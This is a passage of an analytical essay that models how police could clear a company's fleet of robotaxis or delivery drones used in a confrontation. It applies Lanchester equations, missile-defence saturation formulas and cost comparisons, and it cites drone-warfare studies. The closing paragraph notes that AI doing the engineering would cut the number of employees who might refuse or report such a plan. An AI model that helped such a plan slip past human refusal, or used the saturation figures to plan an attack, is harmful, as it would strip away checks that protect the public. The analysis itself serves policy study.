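The police might also have to search for the cars, because they know only what they see or what people report, while a robotaxi owner knows where every car is. *Lanchester Models* (2020), a review of this research, describes irregular wars, where the two sides have very unequal information, as a major subject of recent work, and covers insurgencies in particular.

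MacKay adapts the equations to a few capable units facing a crowd of targets that are easy to find at first and harder to find as they thin out. If the targets are harmless, the number left after t hours is N × e^(−αRt/N). With the same 40 crews, half the cars would be gone after 12 hours instead of 8, and ten would remain after 77. This formula overstates the time needed to clear cars that are blocking a road, because drivers stuck behind them will report them. It is a better fit for cars that keep moving in ordinary traffic, but those cars aren't blocking anything.

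The average also does not show that a few badly placed cars can do most of the harm, as they did in San Francisco. Forty crews could clear the 100 worst-placed cars in under two hours and leave those on quiet side streets until the next day.

### Saturation

For drones, the useful calculation is how many get past the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a formula from missile defence:

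E = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attackers, and D is the number of defensive shots, spread evenly among them. P is the chance that a shot stops its target, Q is the chance that an attacker that gets through completes its mission, and E is the expected number of attackers that succeed.

Setting Q to 1 counts every drone that gets through. If 100 drones each face one shot, on average 8 get through at the 92% success rate of the Navy's cartridge demonstration, and 50 get through at a 50% rate. A second shot at each drone cuts the 8 to less than one and the 50 to 25. At 50%, the defenders would need seven shots per drone, or 700 shots, to bring the average below one.

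Saturation happens when the defenders run out of shots or time. If they have 40 shots against 100 drones and each shot has a 92% chance of hitting, about 63 drones get through. Sixty of those are never shot at, so better accuracy would hardly help.

A large drone attack could use up the interceptors in the US Army's planned counter-drone batteries. According to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, the Army planned nine new batteries. Each would have 15 to 20 launchers with four Coyote interceptors apiece, so it could fire at 60 to 80 drones before reloading. Lasers don't run out of ammunition, but each can deal with only one drone at a time.

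High-power microwaves are the exception because one pulse can disable many drones, so the ratio of shots to drones stops mattering. Pettyjohn and Campbell thought this was the only technology that could stop a large swarm of small drones at once, but warned that its range is only a few kilometres.

The best real success rate in their study is 81%, from an American brigade in the Middle East that shot down 93 of about 115 attack drones between October 2023 and February 2024. The soldiers were not air-defence specialists and had 30 seconds to two minutes to detect, identify and hit each drone. But the drones came in small numbers and never came close to saturating the brigade's defences.

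### What an unarmed drone achieves by getting through

The drones that attacked the brigade's bases carried explosives, so each one that got through could kill people. A delivery drone would carry a parcel, so Q would depend on what its owner wanted it to do.

In a fight with armed officers, Q is close to zero. Fifty unarmed drones that get past the defenders achieve little more than eight would, unless they crash into people. Each one could then injure somebody, so fifty could do much more harm than eight.

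By contrast, a single drone is enough to close a runway. If defenders fire once at each of 100 drones, with a 92% chance of stopping it, the chance of stopping them all is about 0.02%. With ten drones it is 43%. The defenders would need three shots at each of the 100 to cut the chance of any getting through to 5%, assuming that one miss does not make another more likely. Even that might not keep the runway open, since a report of a drone can be enough to close it.

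So the number of drones that get through matters less for both of these tasks than it seems to. It matters most for crashes and for watching an area, where every extra drone helps.

The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones have been strategically irrelevant in Ukraine and Gaza because they cannot take territory, hold ground, seal borders or protect populations. If he is right about armed drones, his argument must apply even more strongly to delivery drones, though disrupting a city for a day would not require any of these abilities.

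### Cost exchange

Drones can also win by being cheaper than whatever stops them. Livingstone reported in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (March 2026) that the United States and its allies had turned to Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. For comparison, Pettyjohn and Campbell priced a DJI Mavic 3 at about $2,000.

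| What the defender fires | Price | Compared with a $2,000 Mavic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shotgun cartridges (Burgess) | about $5 per engagement | 1/400 |
| One 20 mm cannon round (Pettyjohn and Campbell) | $80 | 1/25 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone (Livingstone) | about $1,000 | 1/2 |
| APKWS guided rocket (Pettyjohn and Campbell) | $24,900 | 12 times |
| Coyote interceptor (Pettyjohn and Campbell) | $126,500 | 63 times |
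| Patriot PAC-3 missile (Pettyjohn and Campbell) | $4.19 million | about 2,100 times |

The choice of weapon therefore matters far more than the price of the drone. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the same in Ukraine, where stopping one of Russia's jet-powered drones costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the interceptor.

Destroying a drone can cost more than a single shot, however, because some shots miss and some guns fire in bursts. If $5 engagements succeed half the time, each drone destroyed costs $10 on average. The Army's land-based 20 mm gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, so a one-second burst costs $4,000 to $6,000, more than the price of the Mavic.

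Police facing a company's fleet would mostly use the cheaper countermeasures in the table. Delivery companies don't publish what their aircraft cost, but an 83 lb Amazon drone is surely more expensive than a two-pound Mavic, and nobody is likely to fire a Patriot missile at one over a suburb. The cost comparison is even worse for robotaxi owners. If a tow costs $300, police could remove 1,000 cars for $300,000 and would then hold vehicles worth at least $150 million.

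A legal order costs even less. Ordering a company to ground its drones costs about the same whether it has ten or ten thousand, so the cost per drone falls as the fleet grows, and a large fleet can't overwhelm the order with numbers. But the order works only if someone at the company obeys it. If nobody does, the police can occupy the depots, which mostly takes officers' time.

Cost exchange leaves out the cost of disruption, and including it makes the comparison more favorable to the owner. At Gatwick, at most a few drones caused closures that affected more than 140,000 passengers. If each passenger lost $100 in time and expenses, which is a guess, the total was $14 million.

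Money also matters less in a short confrontation than in a war. Ukraine needs cheap interceptors because it has to stop drones every night for years. In a confrontation that lasts a day or two, the police are much more likely to run out of trained officers than money.

### Does a bigger contest favour the attacker?

Scholars disagree about whether large numbers of cheap machines help attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides grow together, growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

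Their model of a ground invasion shows why. The defender has to guard ten points along a border without knowing where the attack will come, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The most force that can usefully fit at any point counts as one unit. The defender spreads its force evenly across the points, while the attacker concentrates its force.

With one unit on each side, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With two units each, 1.2 units break through, because the defender is still thinly spread. With four each, 0.8 of a unit breaks through again, and with five each, nothing does. At five, the defender has half a unit everywhere, and the attacker can fit at most one unit in any place, which only just matches the defence.

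Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that missile defence would keep favouring the attacker as both sides' forces grew, because interceptors miss and can get in each other's way. For drones, they thought a later shift towards defence was plausible but far from certain. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so enough of them might fill the airspace around what they are protecting.

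American cities are probably still early on this curve. A delivery network can reach thousands of addresses, while few police agencies have an officer trained to disable drones. If both the networks and the number of trained officers doubled, most places would still have no trained officer.

The paper notes that its model covers a single round of fighting, so it leaves out reinforcements, and that the drone result matters less if guns or area weapons do most of the defending, as they probably would in a city. The police can also wait at the drone bases instead of guarding every address, which leaves the owner with too many points to defend.

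Newer simulations suggest caution about any exact number. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one armed swarm defending against another. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger. The researchers limited this result to their scenario, but it is a reason to worry about police who have only short-range shotguns.

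*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) shows that the minimum number of defenders needed depends on how losses are modelled. Against 50 attackers with longer-range weapons, two reasonable methods gave minimums of about 52 and 65. When the defenders had the advantage, the same methods gave 37 and 30. A third method made the defence look much easier, but only because destroyed defenders went on steering the attackers away.

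### Have drones changed war at all?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that drones favour neither attackers nor weak countries. They studied wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found no support for three popular claims: that drones easily get past air defences, let poor countries catch up with rich ones, and make close combat unnecessary. Air defences and jamming worked against drones, the drones needed expensive equipment and skilled people to support them, and ground troops could hide.

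This helps the sceptic's case, because a delivery company's drones have no such support. But the study covers aircraft that weigh more than 600 kg, about 16 times as much as a loaded MK30, and wars fought before small drones became so important in Ukraine. Its conclusion also depends on the defender having working air defences and skilled operators, which most American police forces lack.

*The drone revolution?* criticises this debate for sorting people into enthusiasts and sceptics, two camps it takes from Calcara and colleagues, with little room in between. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn takes a position between them, arguing that autonomy could help either side, depending on how well it works and what it costs. He thought unreliable autonomous weapons would tend to favour defenders, who can more easily change the surroundings to confuse the weapons. For example, traffic cones stopped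 robotaxis in San Francisco, though new software might defeat that trick.

Pettyjohn and Campbell were more worried than Calcara and colleagues. They concluded that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan if Chinese drones overwhelmed its defences, and they blamed this risk on slow purchases of cheap counter-drone weapons. The Army bought only 172 Coyote interceptors in 2022 and 203 in 2023. Over ten years, the Pentagon spent $3.3 billion on lasers, microwaves and similar weapons without getting one into full service.

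According to a February 2026 article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights* (2026), operations in the Middle East and at the US border exposed gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception.

The best objection to using this work here is that the 2025 study leaves out the American homeland because the law there is so different. The work also concerns an enemy state with armed drones and factories to replace them, neither of which a domestic company has. Yet the shortages it describes are probably worse among the police than in the Army.

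### What the equations leave out

All of these calculations start when officers begin work, which may be long after the trouble begins. Suppose officials need 24 hours to decide that a stall of 1,000 cars is deliberate and to order the police in. With the 40 crews from earlier, the episode would last 41 hours in total. Doubling the crews would save about 8 hours, while halving the delay would save 12. A model of towing would cover only the last three days of the Ottawa blockade, and politics explains much of the blockade's remaining length.

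The equations also leave out the crews' other duties. If two officers guard each of the 40 crews, the police need 80 officers at a time for 17 hours, or 170 eight-hour shifts. Those officers couldn't answer other calls, which would matter most during a flood or a riot.

Fear can slow the police even when the machines are harmless. A crew that thinks a parked car might suddenly drive at them will wait for protection, so α falls even though β is still zero. One injury could make crews across the city wait. Fear could also hinder the company, since its staff may be afraid of prison.

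Lanchester's model assumes that units never refuse an order. Officers might refuse to fire over a crowd, but losing one of the 80 would hardly slow the clearance. One unwilling person is a much bigger threat to the owner's plan. If it needs ten employees, and each has a 20% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all ten go along is 11%. If AI did most of the engineering and the plan needed just two people, the chance would rise to 64%.
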